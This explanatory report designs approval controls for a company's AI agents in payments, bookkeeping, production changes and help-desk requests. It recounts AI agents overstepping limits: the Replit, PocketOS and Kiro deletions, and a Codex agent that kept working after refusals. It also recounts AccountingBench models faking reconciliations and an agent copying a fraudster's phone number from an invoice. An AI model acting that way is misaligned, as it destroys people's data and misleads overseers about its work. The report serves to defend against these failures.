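Some victims get money back. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop $1.16bn in 3,900 fraud cases and froze $679m, or 58%. Those cases include other kinds of fraud and exclude all losses the FBI did not pursue, so 58% is far too optimistic for Northmoor's planning.

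Recovering a fraudulent payment can also depend on luck. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon wired more than $6m to a fraudulent account. The account had received money from another victim in March, and its bank had frozen it. That bank asked the city's bank to confirm the wire instructions, which turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the money.

### A $3,200 invoice with a new bank account

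A hinge maker in Ohio has supplied Northmoor for four years. It sends an invoice for $3,200, or about £2,400, which matches the order and the delivery note. The amount is below the £4,000 threshold for established suppliers, so the amount rule would let the agent pay it without approval. But the invoice gives a new bank account. The software compares the account details with the supplier record, finds the difference and holds the payment.

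Northmoor's payment tool takes the account from the record, so it would have sent this payment to the old account even without the hold. The hold is meant to make someone check whether the record should change. A clerk who typed in the new account just to clear the hold could cost Northmoor much more than $3,200, because the company buys about $60,000 of hinges a year.

Northmoor could handle the request like this:

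1. The software stops all payments to the hinge maker, including any that the manager has already approved.
2. A clerk rings the contact in the supplier record, on the number in that record.
3. She asks the contact to read out the new account details. If she read them out herself, a busy person might just say yes.
4. She records whom she spoke to, the number she dialled, the time and the details she heard.
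5. A second clerk compares her note with the request and approves or refuses the change to the record.
6. The manager approves the first payment to the new account.

If the contact has never heard of the new account, the clerk should warn him that someone may be reading his company's email, because the fraudster knew about a real delivery of hinges. Northmoor keeps the old account on file and asks the contact whether the rest of the invoice is genuine. Someone should also search for other messages from the same sender, including any sent to other clerks.

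If the contact does not answer, Northmoor holds the payment. The hinge maker may complain, and a supplier whose account really has changed will be annoyed to be paid late. Northmoor can reduce the annoyance by telling suppliers in advance that it always calls before changing an account. Checking 25 changes a month, at 15 minutes each, would also take more than six hours of staff time.

### Who supplies the telephone number

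The call protects Northmoor only if the phone number comes from a source the fraudster could not have written or altered. Suppose the false invoice includes the line "Questions about our new account? Call Sarah in accounts", followed by a number. An agent preparing the approval request might copy that number into it. The clerk would then call the fraudster, hear the change confirmed and record it as verified.

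This can happen even if the agent follows no malicious instruction. It may search recent emails for the supplier's telephone number and find the newest one in the fraudster's signature. Asking the agent to check the number would not help much, because it would check against the same documents.

Northmoor's software should fetch the contact number from the supplier record, and the agent should not be able to edit that field or put another number on the approval screen. A fraudster could still try to change the telephone number in May and the bank account in June. Northmoor should therefore treat a change of contact as seriously as a change of account, and for 90 days afterwards the software should show the clerk the previous number. If there is no previous number, the clerk can use the number in the signed contract or ask the buyer to confirm in person at the supplier's premises.

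The same principle applies to requests from inside the company. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in the UK, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. He was suspicious at first. Fortune (2024) reported that he put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He sent HK$200m ($25.6m) in 15 transfers.

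Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated imitation. Police told a Hong Kong broadcaster, quoted by Business Insider, that the fraudsters had made the deepfakes from publicly available recordings. The money went to five local bank accounts. About a week later, the employee contacted headquarters and learned that the request was false. Hong Kong police said they had never before seen a fake video conference in this kind of fraud, the South China Morning Post reported.

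The employee looked for more evidence, but all of it came from the people who wanted the money. Calling the finance chief on the number in the staff directory would have been a much better check than a longer or more convincing video meeting. Northmoor's manager should be able to make that call even when the request is marked confidential. If the finance director asks her to release a held payment, she should ring him back, and he should thank her for doing it.

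The conditions would also have helped if Arup had never paid those five accounts before, because a rule holding the first payment to each account would have triggered five holds, no matter who appeared to request the payments.

### What a payee-name check can confirm

Banks in much of Europe now offer a check that compares the payee's name with the name on the account. Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee* describes the steps required in the euro area. The payer gives its bank the payee's name and account identifier. That bank passes them to the payee's bank, which compares them with its customer records and returns a result.

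That result can be a match, a close match, no match or a notice that verification was not possible. For a close match, the payer also sees the name registered to the account, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). Banks in euro-area countries have had to offer the service since 9 October 2025. Those in other EU countries have until 9 July 2027, according to the ECB. More than 2,700 banks and payment companies have joined the common scheme, according to the European Payments Council's *2025* (2026).

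Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024) reproduces the EU rule, which requires the bank to verify the payee before it lets the payer authorise the transfer. The rule applies whatever channel the payer uses, so it would cover an order that an AI agent sends through software as well as one that a clerk types into a website.

Business customers can opt out of the check if they "submit multiple payment orders as a package", according to an industry specialist quoted by Delano, a Luxembourg business magazine. A daily batch of supplier payments is such a package, so a company could switch off the check for most of its supplier payments without much thought. Grabowski notes in *The EU instant payments regulation and payment packages* that the bank must also let these customers opt back in. He says the customer should authenticate a batch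 only after the check, using a code tied to the batch's total and its payees. That would prevent an agent from swapping a payee after a person has approved the batch.

The UK has a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, which compares the payee's name with the sort code and account number. The largest banks introduced it in 2020, and nearly all UK payment providers now offer it. It would not have helped with the hinge maker, whose account is in the United States.

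A mismatch does not block the payment in either system; the payer sees the result and decides whether to go ahead. When an agent prepares payments overnight, nobody is there to see the result, so Northmoor needs a rule for each one. If the name matches, the payment can continue to the other checks. If it is a close match or no match, the software should hold the payment. If the other bank can't answer, the software could let through a payment to an account that Northmoor has paid many times but hold a first payment.

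A match shows only that the account belongs to the payee named in the check, who may not be the supplier. Suppose a false invoice says that the paint company now collects its debts through Apex Receivables Ltd, and gives an account that belongs to Apex. If the agent submits "Apex Receivables Ltd" as the payee, the bank will report a match. The agent therefore has to take the name from the supplier record, and a request to pay a different company needs the same call as a change of account. Names are also weak identifiers, and Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* suggests VAT numbers as a stronger basis for the check.

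Natixis CIB also points out that the EU rules do not require companies to check their whole supplier database. It would still be worth checking it once before an agent starts using it to make payments, because some of the account details may have been wrong for years.

### Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules

This year Nacha, which writes the rules for the ACH payment network in the United States, extended its fraud monitoring requirements from a few types of payment to almost everything the network carries. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* describes two phases. The first, from 20 March 2026, covered all banks that send payments and all business senders with at least 6 million transactions in 2023. The second, from 19 June, added all other business senders, regardless of volume. Because 19 June was a public holiday, the practical deadline was 22 June.

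Each company must have procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that are unauthorised or obtained under "false pretenses". Nacha defines false pretenses as getting someone to pay by misrepresenting who you are, whom you act for or who owns the account. This covers a fraudster posing as a supplier, but not a supplier that delivers poor goods. Companies must review the procedures at least once a year.

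Nacha lets the company choose its procedures. The company may spend less effort on low-risk payments but may not decide that it needs no monitoring. Nacha's examples for senders include controls on changes to suppliers' and employees' payment details. UniBank, a US bank, advises its business customers to require two people for ACH payments where appropriate. If Northmoor were an American company, its six steps for the hinge maker would do much to satisfy the rules.

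The rules leave a large gap for payers because they do not require a company to check a payment before sending it, although Nacha says that doing so gives the best chance of stopping fraud. A company could comply by running a weekly report, which might reveal a fraudulent payment days after it was sent. The rules also do not change who is liable for the loss.

Banks that receive payments must also monitor them, which is a bigger change. American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026* describes their traditional role as passive. These banks can see warning signs that the payer can't, such as a large business payment arriving in a consumer's account, or several similar payments reaching an account opened last week. The receiving bank may delay access to the money or send it back. This could save a payment that Northmoor's own checks missed, but Northmoor could not know in advance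 how well a particular bank monitors payments.

### What the approver sees at release

Once the supplier and the account are right, the remaining danger is that the payment instruction does something the approver does not expect. In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8m in interest but sent nearly $900m, most of it the bank's own money.

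Judge Jesse Furman's opinion of February 2021 explains how the mistake happened. To pay the interest, Citibank's staff had to enter the transaction in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting the principal required settings in three fields. The employee who prepared the transaction filled in only one, believing that was enough. The second employee, who checked it, and the senior manager who gave the final approval believed the same, and the manager wrote when approving it that the principal was going to the internal account.

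The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not show the amount. The staff expected money to leave because the interest had to reach the lenders. The bank found the mistake the next day.

Several lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500m, and Judge Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. According to Mayer Brown (2022), the court reasoned that the loan was not yet due and that the transfer was unusual enough that the lenders should have suspected a mistake. Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, reports that Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, more than two years after the payment.

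A fourth approver with the same training and the same screen would probably have approved the payment too. The reviewers were checking whether their colleague had filled in the form as they all understood it, and the form did not show what the payment would do. If the screen had shown "$894m will leave Citibank today", any of them would have had a reason to stop.

Northmoor's approval screen should therefore show the instruction that the bank is about to receive. For the carton invoice, this would be "£18,400 leaves Northmoor's account today for the account ending 204". The software has to produce that line from the payment file, after every setting has taken effect. If it uses the agent's description of what it intended, the manager will see the intended payment instead of the wrong one in the file.

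For a batch, she also needs to see the total, the number of payments, the largest payment and any account Northmoor is paying for the first time, alongside the figures for an ordinary day. Someone reading forty payments one by one may not notice that they add up to £1.1m when the usual total is £110,000.

### Reconciliation after the money has moved

Reconciliation compares the payments recorded in the company's books with the bank's records. It comes too late to prevent a mistake, but because it uses different evidence, it can catch one that two approvers missed.

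In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which cites a Financial Times report, a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the error. A third employee caught it an hour and a half after the credit went through. Fortune (2025) adds that the employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

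The third employee was looking at the balances, where $81 trillion is hard to miss, while the first two were looking at a transaction, perhaps one of many that day. This difference in evidence mattered more than having a third reviewer. A cap on the size of credits would have been better still, since no customer could be due that much and the software could have refused it. Northmoor's agent already has a cap and cannot request payment of an invoice over £100,000.

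Citi could undo its mistake because the money was still inside the bank. Northmoor's supplier payments go to other banks, so it should reconcile every day, early enough to ask its bank to recall a mistaken payment. An agent can match each bank entry with a ledger entry and list whatever is left over. A person should approve any correction or write-off, and should see the bank's original statement. The invoice agent should not do the reconciliation, because it would be checking its own payments.

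Comparing the ledger with the bank statement will not reveal a false supplier account. If Northmoor had paid the hinge maker's $3,200 to a fraudster, the ledger would show $3,200 paid to the hinge maker and the bank statement would show the same amount leaving. The hinge maker's own records would show no payment, so Northmoor should ask its larger suppliers for a monthly statement of what they have received. It should request the statement through the contact on file.

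### Tests of AI on bookkeeping

A bookkeeping agent can also make the figures agree when they should not. In July 2025 the accounting software company Penrose published AccountingBench, a test in which language models had to close a real software business's books each month for a year. The models had the business's financial records and tools to query and process them. Penrose compared their balances with a professional accountant's.

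The best models' balances were close to correct in the early months but more than 15% out by the end of the year. Each month began with the figures from the month before, so a payment in the wrong category stayed there and made later months harder to reconcile. When a check failed, some models also found unrelated transactions to make the totals match.

Penrose tested the models of mid-2025 on one company's books, and newer models are far more capable, so the error rates are now mostly of historical interest. The test's design is still useful because it exposes errors that a test on single invoices would miss. An agent that processes 99 out of 100 invoices correctly can still leave the books in a poor state by the end of the year if nobody corrects its errors.

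Northmoor could run a similar test on its own records before letting an agent reconcile its accounts. It would give the agent a copy of twelve months of records that the accountants have already closed, and have the agent reconcile them twice. In the first run, the agent would carry its own balances forward, and in the second it would start each month with the accountants' balances. If the December figures are much less accurate in the first run, the agent's mistakes are accumulating, and a person needs to check the books every month before the agent continues.

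The finance team should also plant a few discrepancies that have no legitimate explanation, such as a bank payment with no matching invoice. The agent should report the payment as unexplained. If it invents an invoice or matches the payment to someone else's, it has failed, even if every total agrees. In live use, Northmoor can guard against such errors by letting the agent read the ledger and propose entries but not post them.

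## Approving changes to production systems

Northmoor's bookkeeping agent can propose ledger entries but not post them, and the company can apply the same rule to changes to its live computer systems. Engineers call these production systems, to distinguish them from the test or staging systems where they try things out. Payment limits don't help much here, because a command that costs nothing to run can stop every customer from placing an order.

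### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose the IT team has an operations agent that looks after the website where builders' merchants order fittings. The site has become slow. The agent finds 2 million old price quotes in the database and proposes deleting those more than two years old. Its change request gives the reason, the exact script it would run, the systems affected and a way to undo the change.

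Separate software then does a dry run, which works out the effects of a change without making it on the live system. Here it runs the script on a recent copy of the database. The script deletes 1.9 million quotes, including 340 that belong to orders customers are still waiting for. The agent didn't mention these 340 in its request, because nobody had recorded that the delivery team looks up prices in the old quotes.

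An engineer who did not give the agent the task reviews the request and the dry-run results. She sends the request back and has the agent rewrite the script to skip quotes with open orders and archive the others instead of deleting them. Her approval covers that exact script. If the agent edits a line afterwards, or the number of affected quotes has changed by more than 1% when the script is due to run, the software cancels the approval and sends her a new approval request.

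The release happens in stages. The software moves 1% of the quotes, waits a day, moves another 10%, waits again and then moves the rest. For a change to the website's code, it might first show the new version to one customer in twenty. Northmoor should decide in advance what will halt the release, such as a rise in failed orders, and have software monitor for it.

If something goes wrong, the team rolls the change back by returning the system to its earlier state. Rajeev, the PwC consultant who recommends fixed scripts for critical tasks, told IT Brew that a script can also create an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact reverse operation. Northmoor should test the undo file on the copy during the dry run, so that its first use isn't in a real emergency. A rollback won't undo every effect of a change. If the new version emails wrong prices to 200 customers, restoring the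 old version won't recall the emails.

Correcting a spelling mistake on a help page doesn't need human approval. Automatic tests and an easy rollback are enough when nobody would mind a faulty change staying live for an hour.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Many agents ask for approval by showing a person the command they are about to run, but a command can be a poor guide to what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. It gives the example of an ordinary command to build a program, which can read the developer's private login key and change the developer's settings if one of the program's downloaded components is malicious. A careful reviewer would approve the command, because nothing in its text looks wrong.

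Software that filters commands by their wording has the same weakness. It can block the usual delete command, but an agent can delete the file with a line of Python instead. Such filters were a factor in 52 of the 290 reports.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes appeared to fit the task, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

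YoloFS was tested on only eleven tasks, and the researchers designed both the tasks and the system. It also covers only files, so it could not hold back an instruction to an outside cloud provider. But its approval process would suit Northmoor. The user reviews reversible changes together at the end, but decides beforehand whether to allow anything irreversible, such as reading a password.

### Changes that always wait for a person

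Four kinds of change should wait for approval however confident the agent is:

| Change | Why the agent's confidence is not enough | What the approver needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data or a whole environment | The loss may be permanent, and data that looks unused may matter to another team | What will disappear, what depends on it, and when someone last restored it from a backup |
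| Creating, replacing or widening a credential | The agent could give itself powers that its mandate leaves out | The old and new permissions side by side, the holder and the expiry date |
| Moving, shortening or switching off backups | Nobody may notice until they need one | Which systems lose protection and where the remaining copies are |
| Acting on production during a test task | The agent may have mistaken one system for the other | The live system's name, supplied by the hosting provider and not by the agent |

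Software practitioners already make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% would never allow deletion. More than half (56.1%) would never grant full administrator access. Since most respondents would allow some deletions, requiring approval for them seems more practical than banning them.

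Tencent's CodeBuddy grades permissions mainly by how long they last, and Northmoor could also grade them by environment. A permanent approval to run database scripts is reasonable on a test copy that the team can rebuild in ten minutes, but each script should need its own approval on the live database.

A refusal also has to cover more than the specific command that was refused. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests while debugging with OpenAI's Codex. The agent stopped asking but went on working, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. If Northmoor's engineer refuses to let the agent delete the old quotes, she means that it shouldn't delete them by any method. The database should enforce that by denying the agent's login permission to delete.

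### When nobody can wait

Northmoor should decide in advance what the agent may do on its own if the ordering website goes down while the engineer who approves changes is asleep. A short list would include restarting the web server, returning to the previous version of the site and pausing scheduled jobs. All three are quick to reverse, and the team can rehearse them.

For anything else, the agent rings the on-call engineer. Suppose each call costs £150 in lost orders and her time. If the proposed fix has a 5% chance of being wrong and she would catch 60% of wrong fixes, the call pays for itself when a wrong fix would cost more than £5,000 (£150 / (0.05 × 0.6)). Restarting a server is unlikely to cost that much. Copying last night's backup over the live database could, because it would erase every order placed since. If she doesn't answer, the agent rings a second engineer, and if he doesn't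 answer either, the site stays down.

The on-call engineer may have to make a change without waiting for a colleague's review. Many IT departments keep an emergency login for this, called "break-glass" access after the fire alarms. At Northmoor, the login would expire after an hour, alert the head of IT as soon as the engineer used it, and record every command. The AI agent would never have access to it. Another engineer would review the changes the next working day and reverse any that should not stay.

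The agent should not be able to declare an emergency, and a message asking for help should not be enough to trigger one. The short list becomes available only when the monitoring system reports a failure or the on-call engineer confirms one. Northmoor should also count how often people use the emergency login. If they need it every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow.

The four kinds of change in the table need a person's approval even in an emergency. A stolen password is the hardest case, because the team has to act within minutes. The on-call engineer can disable the login at once, since she can re-enable it later, and wait to replace the password until a colleague is available.

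### Replit and PocketOS

Some of the best-known failures had no approval step before the damaging action. In the Replit incident, Jason Lemkin and the company agree that the agent deleted his database and that the data was recovered. The evidence that the agent had no permission is Lemkin's account and the agent's message that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". A model's apology is weak evidence of what caused an error, so Replit's records would be more reliable.

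Lemkin's complaint was that nobody had asked him, so requiring his approval immediately before the deletion would probably have stopped the harm, provided the request stated that the agent was about to delete the database. Approval would not have prevented the agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered. According to IT Brew, Replit dealt with that separately by making sure the agent searched the company's documentation.

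PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In 2026, a coding agent was working in its staging environment through the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Mondaq's legal commentary, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It used a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions. A single command deleted the production database and the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

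Much of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and reports differ on the damage. Techzine reported that the latest restore point was months old and that PocketOS could not fully recover the data added since then. According to Mondaq's commentary, the company eventually recovered its data after an outage of more than 30 hours. The two may describe different stages of the recovery.

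An approval step could have stopped the deletion before Cursor sent the command or before Railway carried it out. The check in Cursor would have been weaker, because a developer who knew that the agent was working in staging might well have approved deleting what looked like a staging volume. A request from Railway could have named the production database and its backups, and almost anyone at PocketOS would have refused it.

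Railway has since added a delay before deletions. This helps only if someone hears about the deletion in time to cancel it. If Railway asked for confirmation through the same channel as the command, the agent could confirm the deletion itself. The request has to go to a person, through an account the agent's token can't reach. A token limited to website domains would have prevented the deletion even without an approval step, and a separate backup would have made recovery much easier.

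### The Kiro interruption

In December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Customers use the service to track their cloud spending. Nobody disputes that the outage happened or that someone had set up an access role wrongly.

The other details are disputed. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed user error, saying that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, which Amazon says took place outside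 AWS.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's could both be true, since the role may have been too broad and Kiro may have used it to delete the environment. According to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If the newspaper's sources are right, either someone had switched off these requests or an engineer approved the deletion.

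No second engineer approved the deletion beforehand. Such an approval would probably have prevented the interruption if the request had stated that Kiro was about to delete a live environment, because an engineer who had not been struggling with the fault would have had reason to ask for a less drastic fix. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access. That could mean reviewing each change or reviewing who gets access, and either might have prevented the interruption. Reviewing access would have given someone a chance to notice the overly broad role before Kiro used it.

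### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. In one, customers could not check out or see their account information or product prices for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

The dispute is over how far AI was involved. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Roytburg reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had removed that reference before the meeting.

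Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon is using "cause" narrowly, since the engineer was acting on the tool's advice. Still, by Amazon's account, no AI agent changed the website by itself.

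On Amazon's account, the approval that could have helped was a colleague's review of the engineer's change before release, but it is doubtful that it would have. A reviewer who knew the system well might have recognised that the advice was out of date, but one who looked it up might have found the same wiki page. A staged release looks more promising, because if the change had reached 1% of shoppers first, the fault might have appeared there regardless of what the engineer and the reviewer believed.

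Accounts of what Amazon did next also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). CNBC, as cited by Roytburg, obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers working on 335 critical systems had to get two reviews for each change.

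These reports conflict less than they appear to, because a rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviews would add a lot of checking without being a rule about AI. It would also be better than a rule about AI, because it would apply according to which system a change affects and would not rely on engineers to remember and disclose that they had used AI. By Amazon's account, a sign-off for AI-written code would not have applied to the March incident, and a sign-off for AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned where he got the advice.

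### Whether senior engineers have the time

The best evidence on reviewers' time comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at another company, a mid-sized business software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to code that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

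The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
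| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a roughly ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment doubled.

Quality may not have fallen. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Their study also covered only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools.

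Their figures can be used to estimate how much time a senior sign-off rule would take. In a team of nine junior and three senior engineers working at that company's April 2026 pace, the juniors would produce about 396 pull requests a month, 90% of them AI-written. Each senior engineer would have to sign off about 119 AI-written pull requests. At fifteen minutes each, this would take about 30 hours a month, a fifth of their working time. A company that adopts the rule therefore has to take other work away from its senior engineers. If it doesn't, they will probably do what the reviewers at He and colleagues' company did and approve more pull requests without comment.

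Restricting the rule to consequential changes would take much less of the senior engineers' time. If 5% of the juniors' changes delete live data, alter credentials or backups, or affect a critical system, each senior engineer would review about seven a month. Even at an hour each, these reviews would take less than a quarter of the time needed to review every change.

Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), they attributed the extra reviewing to larger and more numerous pull requests, poor quality, pressure to produce, and colleagues who did not look after the code they submitted. Some companies have reached the opposite conclusion to the one Amazon reportedly reached. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code. That can make sense only if automatic tests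 and staged releases catch what a reviewer would have caught, which a company should establish before it stops reviewing.

### When the reviewer is the person at the keyboard

Most of the approvals that coding agents ask for go to whoever is using the agent, not to a senior engineer. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the harm in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often by switching the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. These figures add up to 111, so six reports must involve both problems.

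A clearer prompt might have helped in the 25 cases but not in the 74, where nobody was reading. These counts don't measure how often agents cause harm, because people post about disasters and not about the times when nothing goes wrong. The causes also overlap. Weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's own mistakes to 168, so a perfect reviewer would often have been compensating for faults that someone else should have fixed.

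The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that many practitioners don't read approval prompts carefully even when they leave them on. Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they were probably less careful than they reported. The researchers also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts.

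About three-quarters of respondents, however, said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A prompt about deletion can therefore still make people stop, and a company can preserve this effect by not asking them about everything else. Deadlines weaken this effect. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver, said he wasn't going to read anything and would test the result afterwards.

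Northmoor's engineers could let the agent work freely on a test copy, review all its changes once at the end, and see a prompt only for the four kinds of change that always require approval. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a preference, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If an engineer has approved forty database scripts in a row, the software should not offer to approve the next one for her.

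## Approving access, payroll and staff requests

Having a second engineer approve a database change protects Northmoor only if she is the one using her login. The help desk can give someone else that login in five minutes, and the request would look like any other ticket.

Northmoor's 400 employees send the help desk about 600 requests a month, mostly for password resets, new permissions and changes to personal details. The company wants a support agent to handle as many as it safely can. None of these requests specifies a sum of money, and most of the possible harm comes later, from what someone does with the access.

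### Ranking requests by what they make possible

Northmoor's systems ask for two login factors, which are proofs of who is logging in. The first is a password and the second is usually a code from a phone app. The table ranks common requests by the harm that a wrong approval could lead to:

| Request | Staff time | What a wrong approval makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reset both factors for an IT administrator | 5 minutes | Control of other people's accounts, the backups and the logs |
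| Reset both factors for a payroll clerk | 5 minutes | Access to everyone's pay and bank details, and requests that seem to come from her |
| Let someone edit staff records | 2 minutes | New job titles and line managers, which other software uses to decide permissions and approvers |
| Change one employee's salary account | 3 minutes | The loss of at least a month's pay |
| Reset a password when the employee still has her phone | 2 minutes | Little, unless an intruder has the phone too |
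| Replace a laptop | Half a day | The loss of a laptop |

If the software sends each access request to the line manager named in the staff record, anyone who can edit that name can choose who approves the request.

Dayos, the Singapore company with an agent for IT tickets, treats some of these requests as less consequential. In IMDA's case study, the company's agent completes password resets and access requests without an engineer, on the grounds that both are reversible. The agent proposes an action and the person who raised the ticket confirms it. That works when an employee has forgotten a password, but an impostor who raised the ticket would also confirm the action. Even if an engineer quickly reversed the reset, the impostor could keep any files copied in the meantime.

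Dayos doesn't let the agent modify permissions, but granting an access request usually requires modifying them. Dayos presumably separates routine requests from sensitive ones. A company that copies the scheme would have to put that distinction in writing and decide how the agent identifies who is asking.

### Clorox and Cognizant

Human help desks set a low standard for an agent to beat, if the allegations in one current lawsuit are true. In August 2023 an intruder got into the network of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that had run its help desk for more than a decade. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* sets out what Clorox alleges:

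1. On 11 August 2023 a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password for Okta, a login service. The help-desk worker told the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the worker reset both.
2. The caller said that the second factor wasn't working, and the worker reset it. In later calls that day, the caller got it reset again, along with the Okta password.
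3. The worker also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes.
4. The intruder used this account to learn about the company and pick out an employee in IT security. More calls produced resets for that employee, whose account had privileged access.

Clorox says nobody ever verified the caller's identity. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the lawsuit. In one, the caller says they have no password, and the worker offers to provide it.

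Since January 2023, Clorox's rules had required workers to send callers to MyID, a verification and reset tool. If MyID was down, workers were to ask for the manager's name and the account username. A worker who followed this fallback exactly might still have let the intruder in, because a manager's name is often on LinkedIn and usernames tend to follow a pattern. The rules also required workers to email the employee and the employee's manager after each reset, but Clorox says the worker emailed neither.

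Clorox discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380m, including $49m for repairs. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was "inept". Both companies could be partly right, since a help desk shouldn't give passwords to strangers and a manufacturer should be able to keep working when two accounts are stolen.

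In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the case continue, according to Atkins's *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026). The companies' 2013 contract caps damages, except for gross negligence and breaches of data obligations. According to the law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the court declined to strike out the $380m claim and treated resetting credentials as a critical security function rather than routine administration. Clorox still has to prove its allegations.

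The help-desk worker could skip Clorox's identity check because the reset worked without it. An AI agent might follow the rules more reliably than a worker at the end of a shift, but Northmoor should still build a reset tool that works only after the identity check has succeeded, whether a person or an AI is using it.

### Resetting a login factor

Suppose a payroll clerk leaves her phone on a train and rings the help desk from her sister's number. Calling her back on the number in her staff record, which is how Northmoor verifies suppliers, would reach the lost phone and perhaps a thief. The company could handle the request like this:

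1. The support agent looks for another factor that she registered earlier, such as a spare security key. If she has one, she logs in with it and registers a new phone herself.
2. If she doesn't, the agent blocks the lost phone and ends any open sessions. It needs no approval for this, because a false report would only lock her out for a morning.
3. She goes to the help desk, where a worker compares her face with the photograph in her staff record. At other sites, a supervisor whom the head of IT has named in advance does this and rings the help desk.
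4. A second help-desk worker approves the reset, because her account can open payroll data.
5. The software gives her a code for registering a new phone, which expires after an hour.
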